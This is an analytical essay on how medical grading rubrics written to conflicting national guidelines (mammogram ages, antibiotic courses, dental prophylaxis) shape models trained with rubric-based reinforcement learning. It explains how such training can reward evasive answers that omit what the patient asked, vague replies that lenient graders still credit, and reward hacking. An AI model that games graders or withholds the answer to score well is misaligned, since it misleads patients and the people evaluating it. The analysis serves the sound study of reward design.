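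According to Guideline Central's *Treatment of Acute Uncomplicated Cystitis and Pyelonephritis in Women* (2011), IDSA prefers co-trimoxazole only where resistance is below 20%. By that rule, co-trimoxazole would have been a good first choice in Boston at the time and a poor one in Los Angeles. By the 2010s, about a quarter of urinary *E. coli* nationwide was resistant to it, so the criterion "recommends co-trimoxazole" would have been wrong for many American women even with IDSA's guideline unchanged.

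The 20% limit comes partly from expert opinion, but an invented example shows why there has to be a limit somewhere. Suppose co-trimoxazole cures 90% of women whose bacteria are susceptible and 50% of those whose bacteria are resistant, since many bladder infections clear up unaided. Nitrofurantoin cures 82% whichever kind they have. If a proportion *p* of infections are resistant, the cure rate for co-trimoxazole is

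$$0.9(1-p) + 0.5p = 0.9 - 0.4p$$

Co-trimoxazole then cures 86% of women where resistance is 10%, more than nitrofurantoin does, but only 78% where resistance is 30%. The two drugs have the same cure rate where resistance is 20%.

Laboratory figures usually overstate resistance in ordinary infections, because doctors are more likely to send a sample when treatment has failed. This is one reason NICE can still list trimethoprim. NICE considers resistance less likely in younger women who have not taken the drug in the past three months and who live where resistance is low. A criterion that rewards trimethoprim in England therefore needs to specify which women it applies to.

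Australia went further in 2025, when its national guidelines moved trimethoprim from first choice to third because of resistant *E. coli*, according to Australian Pharmacist's *Therapeutic Guidelines overhaul UTI treatment*. Five days of nitrofurantoin and a single dose of fosfomycin now rank ahead of it. Resistance can also vary a lot within one small country. In *Uncomplicated UTI in nonpregnant females*, Ireland's health service, the HSE, tells doctors to choose by local resistance rates where they have them.

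English prescribing records suggest that one patient's treatment can affect others. *Nitrofurantoin* (Kashouris, Joseph and Lewis, 2023) cites an analysis of infections between 2012 and 2014, which found that more people had bloodstream infections with trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* where family doctors prescribed more trimethoprim relative to nitrofurantoin. This association doesn't prove that the prescriptions caused the infections, but that explanation is plausible, and the health service later paid local organisations to reduce their use of trimethoprim.

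A rubric written for one conversation will usually leave out the harm that antibiotic resistance does to other patients. The father of the girl with the sore throat would like her to feel better 16 hours sooner, and nobody else in the conversation has a reason to object. NICE's advice to wait looks overcautious unless the doctor also considers the next child with a resistant infection. If a criterion led a chatbot to recommend the same drug to millions of people, resistance to that drug would probably rise, and the criterion would become a worse guide to treatment.

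### Do shorter courses work?

A shorter course exposes bacteria to the drug for less time, so it should encourage less resistance, but it is worth using only if it still cures people.

For strep throat, a Swedish trial published in 2019 compared five days of penicillin, taken four times a day, with ten days, taken three times a day. About 90% of patients recovered on the short course, compared with 93% on the long one. The short course cleared the bacteria from the throat in 80% of patients, compared with 91% for the long one. NICE advises five to ten days, saying that five may be enough to cure the symptoms but ten may be better at eliminating the bacteria. The CDC recommends ten days.

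These results favour five days of treatment for a child in Leeds. They are less reassuring where rheumatic fever is common, because doctors there are mainly trying to eliminate the bacteria. In New Zealand, researchers followed patients after doctors widely shortened treatment for strep throat. *Shorter, Safer, Smarter*, a summary by the American infection-control society SHEA, says the findings supported shorter treatment for low-risk patients, none of whom developed rheumatic fever. However, the study was too small to detect such a rare complication, and Māori and Pacific patients aged 3 to 35 continued to receive ten days of treatment.

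The evidence for three days of nitrofurantoin is much weaker than NICE's firm wording suggests. Kashouris and colleagues compared 27 guidelines and found that most recommended at least five days, with the UK, Norway and Finland the main exceptions. France did not recommend the drug, because of its toxicity. NICE relied on a review in which three days of antibiotics worked as well as five, but nearly all its three-day courses were of quinolones, a different class of drug. No trial had tested three days of nitrofurantoin at the British dose.

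The indirect evidence favours five days of nitrofurantoin over three. A 2015 meta-analysis found that the drug cured 79–92% of women who took it for five or seven days, but 61–70% of those who took it for three. In Dutch records from the 1990s, 18.9% of patients needed another antibiotic within a month of a three-day course, compared with 13.1% after five days and 12.5% after seven. The Dutch patients were not randomly assigned, and the three-day trials were few and small, so the true difference could be smaller. The DURATION UTI trial, which compares courses of one to five days, could settle the question. The University of Oxford's *DURATIONS UTI* gives the trial's end date as February 2026, but the results have not been published yet.

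A better trial has already weakened one national recommendation. Llor, Monfà and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical and bacteriological effectiveness of three different short-course antibiotic regimens*, randomly assigned 768 Spanish women with symptoms of a bladder infection to one of four treatments. The table gives the proportion whose symptoms had gone after a week:

| Treatment | Symptoms gone by day 7 |
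|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin for 5 days | 74% |
| Pivmecillinam for 3 days | 70% |
| Fosfomycin, two doses | 67% |
| Fosfomycin, one dose | 59% |

Spanish guidelines recommend the single dose of fosfomycin, according to *Cost-Effectiveness of short-course antibiotic regimens for uncomplicated lower urinary tract infections* (2026). Only nitrofurantoin's advantage over that dose was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The women and their doctors knew which drug each woman was taking, which could have influenced the reports of symptoms. Even so, a Spanish criterion that rewards one dose of fosfomycin now rewards the treatment that did worst in a large Spanish trial. The trial can't show whether the NICE or IDSA recommendation is better, because it did not include a three-day course of nitrofurantoin, and the women took nitrofurantoin three times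 a day, while both guidelines advise twice.

### Antibiotics before dental work

A 60-year-old man with an artificial heart valve needs a tooth removed and asks whether he should take an antibiotic first. Dental work can release mouth bacteria into the blood, where they sometimes settle on a damaged or artificial valve and cause infective endocarditis, a dangerous infection of the heart's lining. The American Heart Association and ESC recommend a single 2 g dose of amoxicillin 30 to 60 minutes before the procedure for people at the highest risk, including those with an artificial valve or previous endocarditis. NICE does not recommend antibiotics routinely, even for these patients.

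| | American Heart Association and ESC | NICE |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Tells him to take one dose of amoxicillin before the extraction | Explains that dentists don't routinely give antibiotics for this |
| Negative | Tells him he doesn't need an antibiotic | Tells him he must have an antibiotic |

The bodies disagree about whether to treat, mostly because they disagree on the factual question of whether one dose of antibiotics prevents endocarditis. Resistance has little to do with it, because few people qualify and each takes only one dose. No randomised trial has tested whether the dose works, and the infection is so rare that a trial would need tens of thousands of patients.

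In 2008, NICE advised against giving patients antibiotics before dental work to prevent endocarditis. It reasoned that daily toothbrushing also releases bacteria into the blood, so antibiotics for an occasional dental visit might achieve little while exposing patients to allergic reactions. Mark Dayer and colleagues reported in 2015 that preventive prescriptions in England then fell by about 80%, and that by 2013 there were about 35 more cases of endocarditis a month than the earlier trend predicted. Better diagnosis and an ageing population could explain some of that rise. Martin Thornhill and colleagues later examined insurance records for nearly eight million Americans. Among high-risk people who had invasive dental work, those who took an antibiotic first were about half as likely to develop endocarditis, and the difference was larger after extractions.

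The evidence now leans towards giving this man the dose. In 2023, the ESC raised its recommendation of antibiotics for people like him to its strongest class, and Scottish dentists are now advised to discuss antibiotics with the highest-risk patients. NICE softened its advice against antibiotics in 2016 by adding the word "routinely", so an English dentist can give him amoxicillin without departing from it. A criterion that penalises any mention of antibiotics would therefore be stricter than the NICE guideline.

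If the man is allergic to penicillin, the date of the guideline also matters. The American Heart Association's 2007 guidance offered clindamycin as an alternative, but the association withdrew that option in 2021 because even one dose can cause a severe bowel infection. The ESC now also tells dentists to avoid the drug. A rubric writer who learned the older advice could still award points for it.

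## What does a model learn from contradictory criteria?

One answer can earn full marks from both an American and a British rubric when their guidelines overlap. For strep throat, NICE recommends five to ten days of penicillin and the CDC recommends ten, so prescribing ten days follows both. But if a 42-year-old woman asks when to start mammograms, no single answer can earn full marks from both rubrics, because the USPSTF recommends starting now and the UK programme recommends waiting until 50.

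### Contradictions and disagreements

Zadrozny, Hematialam and Garbayo (2017), in *Towards Semantic Modeling of Contradictions and Disagreements*, say that two guidelines *contradict* each other if nobody could follow both, as when one recommends yearly mammograms and the other recommends them every two years. Guidelines *disagree* if they differ but some course of action satisfies both. For example, if one body recommends at least 150 minutes of exercise a week and another recommends 150 to 300, anyone who exercises for 180 minutes a week satisfies both.

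The test is whether the values that the two guidelines permit overlap. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the two sets of permitted values, then in set notation

$$\text{contradiction: } a_1 \cap a_2 = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{disagreement: } a_1 \cap a_2 \neq \varnothing \text{ and } a_1 \neq a_2$$

The penicillin recommendations overlap at ten days. NICE's three days of nitrofurantoin for a bladder infection and IDSA's five days don't overlap at all.

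Adding a guideline can remove the overlap. Zadrozny and Garbayo applied a later version of the test to the three breast-screening recommendations described earlier. Yearly mammograms can satisfy two of them, but no schedule satisfies all three, because the third is for a mammogram every two years.

A rubric can turn a disagreement between guidelines into a contradiction, because a grader checks what an answer says, not what the patient ends up doing. "Take penicillin for ten days" follows NICE, but it would fail the criterion "explains that five days may be enough". An answer can lose points even when both guidelines lead to the same treatment. *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026) points out that different guidelines can reach one outcome through different steps, and that a reward based on a single reference path penalises the others. For example, an English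 doctor might prescribe a statin to a woman with diabetes because of her QRISK3 score, while an American doctor prescribes it because she is over 40. An answer that gives the English reason would fail a criterion that requires the American one.

### Conflict within one rubric and between rubrics

Suppose a rubric combines the American and British advice on mammograms for a woman in her forties. It awards 7 points for recommending a mammogram now and 7 for explaining that routine screening starts at 50. It also deducts 10 points for telling her to have routine mammograms now and 10 for telling her to wait. An answer that follows either guideline earns 7 points and loses 10, for a total of −3. An answer that doesn't mention a starting age scores 0, so training on this rubric would teach the model to leave the age out.

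Anyone who reads that whole rubric can spot the mistake, but a conflict between rubrics is harder to find. A doctor in Ohio writes a rubric for one woman's question, and a doctor in Leeds writes one for another woman's nearly identical question. Each rubric makes sense by itself, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time would pass both.

The model sees the women's questions but not where the doctors work. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information *hidden context*, meaning information that affects the feedback but is absent from the data that the reward is learned from. Its example is an imagined college admissions chatbot that learns from customers' ratings. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention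 it less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant. When a patient's country is unstated, a model can likewise learn to favour the more common guideline, to the detriment of patients to whom the less common one applies.

### What each answer earns

The following calculation uses invented points. The 42-year-old does not say where she lives. A share *p* of the rubrics for questions like hers follow the American guideline, and the rest follow the British one. An answer earns 7 points if it gives the recommendation that the rubric follows, and loses 10 if it gives the opposite one. All answers do equally well on the other criteria. The average rewards are

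$$\text{American answer: } 7p - 10(1-p) = 17p - 10$$

$$\text{British answer: } 7(1-p) - 10p = 7 - 17p$$

An answer that stays silent on when to start averages 0.

| Share of American rubrics | American answer | British answer | Silence | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −4.9 | 1.9 | 0 | British |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Silence |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | −4.9 | 0 | American |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | −8.3 | 0 | American |

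The American answer scores higher than silence when *p* is above 10/17 (about 0.59), and the British answer does so when *p* is below 7/17 (about 0.41). Silence scores highest between those values, and outside them the best policy is to give every woman the majority's guideline.

The model could stay silent on her question without refusing to respond. It could write a fluent answer that explains false alarms, tells her to have any lump checked and suggests that she talk to her doctor, but leaves out the one thing she asked.

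Silence scores highest only if the penalty is larger than the reward. With the 6 and −5 points in the earlier mammogram rubrics, one of the two guidelines always averages more than 0, so the majority guideline scores highest at every value of *p* except an exact tie. How a team handles negative criteria matters less. If it rewords them positively, as Gunjal and colleagues did, the matching answer earns 17 points, silence earns 10 and the opposite answer earns 0. The thresholds remain 0.41 and 0.59, but silence now earns 10 out of 17 points for avoiding an error.

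Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive the same kind of threshold for factual questions in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) and "I don't know" earns 0, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With a reward of 7 and a penalty of 10, *t* is 10/17. They worry that most benchmarks have no such penalty, so a model scores best by guessing. They recommend stating the threshold in the question.

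However, learning more medicine can make a model more confident about a fact, but it would not help the model work out which doctor wrote the rubric. A model that knew both guidelines perfectly would still score highest by not answering at *p* = 0.5. A penalty also does not guarantee that a model will judge well when to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains models with a similar scoring rule, notes that the rule gives an incentive but does not ensure that a model knows its chance of being right.

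The result changes again if developers train on comparisons between answers instead of on points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning then ranks answers by *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people prefer an answer to the alternatives. American doctors would put the American answer first, silence second and the British answer last, and British doctors would do the reverse. Against its two rivals, the American answer would average 2*p* wins, the British answer 2(1 − *p*) and silence 1. The answer favored by more than half of the doctors therefore ranks first. Silence never ranks above both other answers, because a comparison records which answer is better but not how harmful the worse one is.

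### Why the model doesn't learn a mixture

One might expect a model trained with 70% American rubrics to give the American answer about 70% of the time. Maximising reward does not lead there. If the model gives the American answer with probability *q* and the British answer otherwise, its average reward is

$$q(17p - 10) + (1 - q)(7 - 17p)$$

This is a straight line in *q*, so its highest point is at one end. At *p* = 0.7, always giving the American answer scores 1.9, while a 70–30 mixture scores −0.14, slightly worse than giving no answer.

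Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this concentration on one outcome results from maximising average reward, however thoroughly the model explores. In one test, a program moved around a grid with four equally good regions. When trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the method used in the medical projects described earlier, the program put most of the probability on one region. It spread its attempts across all four when each reward was divided by how often its outcome occurred in the group of attempts.

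That correction is designed to produce a mixture of answers in proportion to reward rather than to the rubrics, and it assumes that no reward is negative. A proportional mixture would be bad medical practice anyway, because a random 30% of women would get the British answer, wherever they lived.

Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which prevents complete concentration. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under such a penalty:

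$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y \mid x)/\beta}$$

Here *π*₀ is the starting model, *R* is the reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose each mammogram rubric has ten positive points and scores are divided by that total, so that at *p* = 0.7 the American answer leads the British one by 0.68. Training then multiplies the odds of the American answer over the British one by about 30 if *β* = 0.2, but only by about 2 if *β* = 1. The final mix of answers therefore depends on the *β* the developer chooses and on how likely the starting model was to give each answer. It would match the share of American rubrics only by coincidence.

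### An answer that reports both guidelines

The model could also tell the woman that American advice is to have a mammogram every two years from 40, and that routine screening in the UK starts at 50. This answer earns 7 points under either rubric because it includes the recommendation each one rewards. It may also lose 10 points, depending on how the grader reads the negative criterion.

Suppose the American rubric deducts points if the answer "tells her to wait until 50". One grader might apply this only to advice addressed to her, so the answer would earn 7 every time, more than any other answer averages when the rubrics are mixed. Another might apply it to any statement that screening starts at 50, even one attributed to the UK, so the answer would score −3 every time, which is worse than saying nothing. How the grader reads that phrase therefore determines whether training encourages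 the model to explain the disagreement or hide it.

Real graders would probably be inconsistent. If a grader wrongly deducts the points with probability *s*, the answer averages 7 − 10*s*, which is better than silence as long as *s* is below 0.7. When most rubrics are American, the answer also has to score higher than the majority's guideline, which requires *s* < 1.7(1 − *p*). That limit is 51% at *p* = 0.7 but only 17% at *p* = 0.9, so a minority guideline is hardest to keep in the answer when few rubrics follow it.

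Under some grading instructions, a criterion's exact wording determines whether an answer loses points. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark for legal questions, instructs its grader to deduct points if the answer matches the criterion's negative description, and to ignore any description of a good answer. An answer that reports both guidelines would then match "states that routine screening starts at 50" but arguably not "tells her to wait until 50". A doctor writing the criterion could use either phrase without noticing that the choice could affect the score.

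A grader can be too strict about positive criteria as well. If it doesn't count reporting the American recommendation as recommending a mammogram, the answer doesn't earn the 7 points and scores no higher than one that says nothing.

Graders can also be too generous. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asked how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions and gave no schedule, but the grader still awarded the points.

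To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that the grader had credited during training and deleted the content each criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still awarded the points in 82% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in about 70%. Graders like these could give "advice varies by country, so ask your doctor" as many points as an answer that gives both starting ages. The vague answer is also easier for the model to produce, since it contains no ages to get wrong.

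Some bad incentives would remain even with better graders. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on medical and scientific questions made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, even when the graders were stronger. A model that earns points for reporting two guidelines may list several more, leaving the person asking to work out which one applies to them.

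### When the question reveals the country

If the woman mentions that she lives in Leeds, the model can learn a separate answer for questions like hers. *p* is then the share of British questions graded by American rubrics. If every doctor follows the guideline of the patient's country, that share is 0 and the British answer earns 7 every time. The model can also earn 7 by giving the American answer to women in Ohio, so the contradiction disappears.

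This only works if the doctors who write the rubrics take the patient's location into account. Suppose 70% of the rubrics for women who say they live in Leeds follow American guidelines because the doctors never considered the country. The American answer would still earn the most reward, and the model would learn to give these women American advice.

A small clue in the question can also have a large effect on the answer. Suppose half of all mammogram rubrics are American, but only 35% are when the question contains the word "mum". A model would then score best by avoiding a recommendation on the general question, but by giving the British answer to a woman who writes "mum". A patient's spelling could therefore determine whether she gets a firm answer or an evasive one, and an Australian who writes "mum" might get the British answer.

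### When the sampled answers split

Group Relative Policy Optimization compares several answers to one question, all scored with the same rubric. Suppose the model writes four answers that follow the American guideline and four that follow the British one. If the rubric is American, each American answer earns 7 and each British answer earns −10. The average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 8.5, so the standardised rewards are +1 for the American answers and −1 for the British ones. If the rubric is British, the signs are reversed.

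The sizes of the reward and penalty do not affect the result, because any group split evenly between two scores gives +1 and −1. Over many questions, the average push towards the American answer is 2*p* − 1, which is positive whenever more than half of the rubrics are American. Training does not reinforce silence, because the model produced no silent answers.

The outcome is different if two of the eight answers are silent and the others split evenly:

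| Answer | American rubric | British rubric | Average if *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American (3 answers) | +1.10 | −1.20 | −0.05 |
| British (3 answers) | −1.20 | +1.10 | −0.05 |
| Silent (2 answers) | +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Each rubric pushes the model strongly towards one guideline and away from the other, and over time these pushes nearly cancel out. Each rubric also pushes it slightly towards saying nothing, and these small pushes add up. A developer who looked at only a few training steps would see the model move back and forth between guidelines, and might miss the gradual drift towards silence.

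The same limit applies to answers that report both guidelines. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) notes that this kind of training can't strengthen a type of answer that the model never produces. The model therefore has to write an answer that reports both guidelines before training can reinforce it, however well a grader would score that answer.

Contradictory criteria also make the rest of the rubric harder to learn. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) explains that the method needs rewards to vary when answers differ in quality. A guideline conflict adds a lot of variation that has little to do with quality. If half the answers in a group leave out false alarms, a point worth 3 points in the rubric, and the answers are otherwise equal, the two halves score 2 standard deviations apart. If the group is also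 split evenly over the starting age, the same omission makes a difference of only about 0.35 standard deviations, so the model gets a much weaker signal to mention false alarms.

A milder form of this problem is common even when the criteria are compatible. *CoCA* (2026) found that training often made an answer more likely even though it failed a criterion, or less likely even though it met one. These conflicts arise whenever an answer is good in some respects and poor in others.

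### Experiments with unreliable rewards

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on rubrics that follow conflicting national guidelines. The closest evidence comes from studies of rewards that are sometimes wrong.

Rad and colleagues model a grader that accepts some bad answers and rejects some good ones. The outcome depends on

$$J = \text{share of good answers accepted} - \text{share of bad answers accepted}$$

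When *J* is positive, the errors only slow learning down and good answers eventually take over, but when it is negative, bad answers take over. The researchers trained a small model to write Python code with deliberately corrupted rewards. As they predicted, its accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

For women in Leeds, the British answer is the good one. If the model gives only British and American answers, a share 1 − *p* of the rubrics accept the British answer and a share *p* accept the American one, so *J* = 1 − 2*p*. At *p* = 0.7, *J* is −0.4, and the theory predicts that the British answer will disappear even though 30% of the rubrics reward it. For women in Ohio who ask the same question, the American answer is the good one, so *J* is +0.4 and training looks like a complete success.

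Researchers disagree about how much harm a positive but imperfect signal does. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves that training on randomly flipped rewards still improves the starting model, but to a lower final accuracy than training on correct rewards. Rad and colleagues predict that the model reaches the same final accuracy as it would with correct rewards, but more slowly. The results probably differ because Rad and colleagues' main analysis leaves out the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

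Wrong answer keys do more damage than some earlier experiments suggested. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined a set of maths problems whose answers were supposedly all wrong and found that at least 16% were right. With those removed, a model trained on the remaining wrong answers scored 8–10% lower than one trained on correct answers. When half the answers were wrong, none of the proposed algorithmic fixes they tested did noticeably better than the basic method.

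Zhu and Kang also tested real human mistakes. Of 600 database questions with human-written solutions, 372 needed correcting, and training on the uncorrected set lowered accuracy by 5–12%. These mistakes resemble a guideline conflict more than random flipping does, because they depend on the question. The researchers point out that many corrections for noisy rewards assume independent errors at a known rate. Errors from a guideline conflict are not independent, because a doctor who uses American thresholds makes the same "error" for every British patient.

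The most relevant medical experiment gives more encouraging results, but it compares graders, not criteria. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on HealthBench with different grading models and had three stronger models score the results. Graders that agreed more with the stronger models did not always train better models. One model reached 0.46 when trained with one grader but 0.37 with another that agreed more with the stronger models. However, training with a very weak grader left the smallest model's score well below where it had started.

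Cheap graders can therefore work well, but these results give little reason to worry less about conflicting guidelines. Every grader in the study used the same physician-written criteria, and so did the models that scored the final answers. If a criterion followed the wrong country's guideline, the model would learn the mistake in training and score higher for it in the evaluation.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) comes closer to the problem by deliberately adding flawed criteria to rubrics. One type looks professional but contains an incorrect assumption about the task, so a grader who follows it rewards or penalises the wrong thing. An American starting age in a rubric for a woman in Leeds fits that description, though the instructions for creating these flaws don't mention guidelines.

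Grouping criteria, a method meant to fix another problem, could make false penalties larger. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that adding up points lets a model meet easy criteria in place of the one that matters, which is how an answer that omits the starting age can score well. The paper proposes giving credit for a group of related criteria only when an answer meets all of them. If a rubric grouped the starting age with the advice on false alarms and lumps, an answer that omitted the age would earn nothing from that group. But an answer that was correct under British guidelines would also earn nothing from that group in an American rubric, even for the advice that both countries share.

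A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write an American and a British rubric for each of several hundred questions, train copies of one model on different mixes of the two, and count how many answers follow each guideline, report both or give neither recommendation. With the points used here, answers that give neither should become common only when the American share is between about 0.41 and 0.59. Repeating the runs with a grader that accepts attributed statements, and then with one that penalises them, would show how much the results depend on the way the grader reads such statements.

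## Whose guidelines do existing medical rubrics contain?

The mammogram calculations assumed a known share of American rubrics, but nobody appears to have measured that share in a real medical benchmark. To measure it, researchers would have to trace thousands of criteria to a guideline and check what other countries' guidelines recommend on the same point. Some researchers have done parts of this work by counting how many criteria match any guideline and by rewriting criteria for another country to see which grades change.

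### How closely criteria follow guidelines

HealthBench Professional contains 525 conversations started by medical professionals, with 1,135 criteria. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid used it to find out whether doctors who write criteria draw on their own experience with patients or mostly repeat authoritative documents. A Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, first set aside criteria about matters such as formatting, and the researchers checked these by hand. The model then compared each clinical criterion with a guideline or similar document, looking for a supporting passage to quote.

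| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage in the document supports the criterion | 881 |
| The document doesn't cover the point | 67 |
| The document contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The document notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion is not clinical | 150 |

Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) were supported. After inspecting the results by hand, Kaul and Khurshid assumed an error rate of at most 3% and lowered their claim to 86%. They contrast this with large studies in which doctors followed guidelines only 55–60% of the time, as part of their case for judging medical AI by patient outcomes. The comparison is rough, because a doctor may depart from a guideline for reasons that never come up in a written conversation, such as a patient refusing treatment.

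The 28 contradictions are little evidence of conflict between countries. A criterion counts as supported if it matches the document consulted, whatever other bodies recommend. "States that 134/84 is stage 1 hypertension" would be among the 881 supported criteria if the model consulted the ACC/AHA guideline, even though NICE, ESC and JSH all disagree. "Explains that routine mammograms start at 50" would also be supported if the model consulted the British programme's advice. A benchmark could therefore contain American and British criteria that contradict each other, and this method would count both as supported. The figure of 28 is also an unreliable count of criteria that contradict their own source, because it is about 3% of the clinical criteria and the presumed error rate is up to 3%.

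The count shows that a guideline supports most of the clinical content in this benchmark. Where guideline bodies disagree, the benchmark's criteria will usually follow one body's recommendation over another's.

### The same answers, graded twice

Hisada and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of using another country's criteria. They prepared two Japanese versions of the rubrics for 79 HealthBench consultations in which a patient or other layperson asks for advice. One is a machine translation with 1,030 criteria, and the other, JHealthBench-L, has 1,022 criteria adapted to Japanese practice.

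OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched Japanese government, medical-society and drug-label sources and drafted changes for the adapted version. A specialist then accepted, rewrote or deleted each criterion, and two other doctors reviewed the result. The specialists kept the model's draft for about 81% of criteria and wrote 4% from scratch. The team planned on about an hour of doctors' time per consultation.

Eighteen models answered every consultation three times. In 44 consultations, the conversation was the same in both versions, so the researchers could grade identical answers under both rubrics. Because a grading model's verdict on the same answer can vary, they measured this variation on unchanged criteria.

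| Criteria | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Same text and points in both versions | 7.3% |
| Any change of text | 17.7% |
| Translated differently, with the same meaning | 10.7% |
| Content adapted to Japan | 25.5% |

Rewording a criterion flipped some verdicts even when its meaning stayed the same. The fairest comparison is therefore between the 25.5% of verdicts that changed on the adapted criteria and the 10.7% that changed with rewording alone. The difference suggests that the Japanese content changed about 15 in every 100 verdicts on the adapted criteria.

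The ranking of the models barely moved. The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and counts how many stay in the same order. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, and the reported value of 0.817 corresponds to 139 pairs that kept their order and 14 that swapped:

$$\tau = \frac{139 - 14}{153} \approx 0.817$$

The top two and bottom three models kept their places, and the average score rose only from 0.424 to 0.451. On the 44 consultations with identical conversations, the average rise was 0.018, too small to distinguish from zero. Some adapted criteria are easier to meet and others harder, so their effects partly cancel. A criterion that wrongly penalises every model also doesn't change the ranking.

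Translated rubrics might be good enough for choosing between models, but the leaderboard alone is a poor reason to train on them. A wrong criterion for one question affects what the model learns about that question, even if it makes no difference to the average over all 79.

The study also comes closest to measuring false penalties. On negative criteria adapted to Japan, answers lost marks 7.1 percentage points less often under the adapted version than under the translation, though the uncertainty is wide, from 0.6 to 11.7 points. The researchers chose consultations partly by how much adaptation they seemed to need, so none of these figures can be taken as a rate for HealthBench as a whole.

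### Guidelines, phone numbers and prices

The study's most striking example, a consultation about acute chest pain originally in Brazilian Portuguese, has little to do with guidelines. One answer, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, advised calling 119 (Japan's ambulance number), not driving, and using the #7119 advice line. It scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one, although only four of the 25 verdicts changed.

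One of those four criteria, worth nine points, required a Brazilian emergency number in the translated rubric, and none of the 54 answers from the 18 models met it. Forty-eight answers met the Japanese version, and the other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. Both versions call for the same action by the patient, so a rubric writer could remove the conflict by asking for "the local emergency number". The translated rubric also penalised answers that did not mention taking aspirin. That conflict is about treatment and is harder to fix by rewording.

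The specialists recorded why they had revised each consultation, choosing from 14 categories. They used at least one category in 54 of the 79 consultations, and could choose several for the same one. The five most common were:

| Reason for revision | Consultations |
|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 19 |
| Drugs and devices | 15 |
| Care pathways and referral | 14 |
| Language | 11 |
| Emergency contacts | 10 |

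Guidelines were the most common single reason, but the other four reasons combined came up far more often. The 19 guideline cases may not all be conflicts, since a Japanese guideline can give the same advice as the one it replaces.

The switch from American to Japanese blood-pressure stages reflects a real conflict, because it changes the correct answer for a reading of 134/84. Cancer screening guidelines also conflict. For a 50-year-old with no family history of cancer, the adapted rubric gives points for explaining that a negative stool test should be repeated every year. An answer that gave England's two-year interval would miss those points.

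Differences between countries' drugs can also make a rubric wrong, even when the countries' guidelines agree. Hisada and colleagues briefed their doctors with an Italian conversation about a cough syrup. If a translator had only changed the syrup's name to that of a Japanese product, the rubric would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product, because its ingredients are different.

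An Indian study found a similar mixture. Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, tested Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and reproductive health. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a women's charity in Mumbai, developed it for an underserved community in the city. The researchers found 637 HealthBench questions on the subject and tried the 330 that consist of a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244 of them. The automatic grader gave consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly. Two reviewers looked for the reasons and described seven examples:

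| Question | What the criterion expected | Source of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | Legal protection in the United States | Law |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | A list of high-mercury fish to avoid, such as shark and tilefish | Local food |
| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | American insurance cover and dollar prices | Prices |
| What does IVF cost? | Estimates for several world regions | Prices |
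| What can help with depression after childbirth? | Names of prescription drugs | Drug availability and the chatbot's purpose |
| Is a period two weeks late normal? | A pregnancy test "if sexually active" | Wording |
| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice for a woman aged 48, not for 48 hours of bleeding | Ambiguity |

None of these examples shows two guideline bodies giving opposite advice about the same patient. The fish list comes closest, but the reviewers objected that it covers fish from American shops, while Myna Bolo recommended Indian fish such as rohu and katla.

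Some of the penalties are also easier to defend than others. The woman asking about depression had given birth two weeks earlier, was crying every day and wrote that she wanted medicines. Myna Bolo suggested warm turmeric milk, meditation and chamomile tea, and seeing a doctor or therapist if the feelings did not go away. The reviewers object that the drugs in the criterion are not available in India, at least without a prescription. But one of them, sertraline, needs a prescription in the United States too. An answer explaining that a doctor could prescribe an antidepressant would have been more useful to her, even in Mumbai and even from a chatbot not meant to recommend drugs.

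The breastfeeding penalty is clearly unfair to Myna Bolo, which serves women in one Indian city and correctly told them that no law forbids breastfeeding. A criterion requiring some mention of other countries' laws would be more reasonable for a chatbot with users worldwide, because the question doesn't include where the woman lives.

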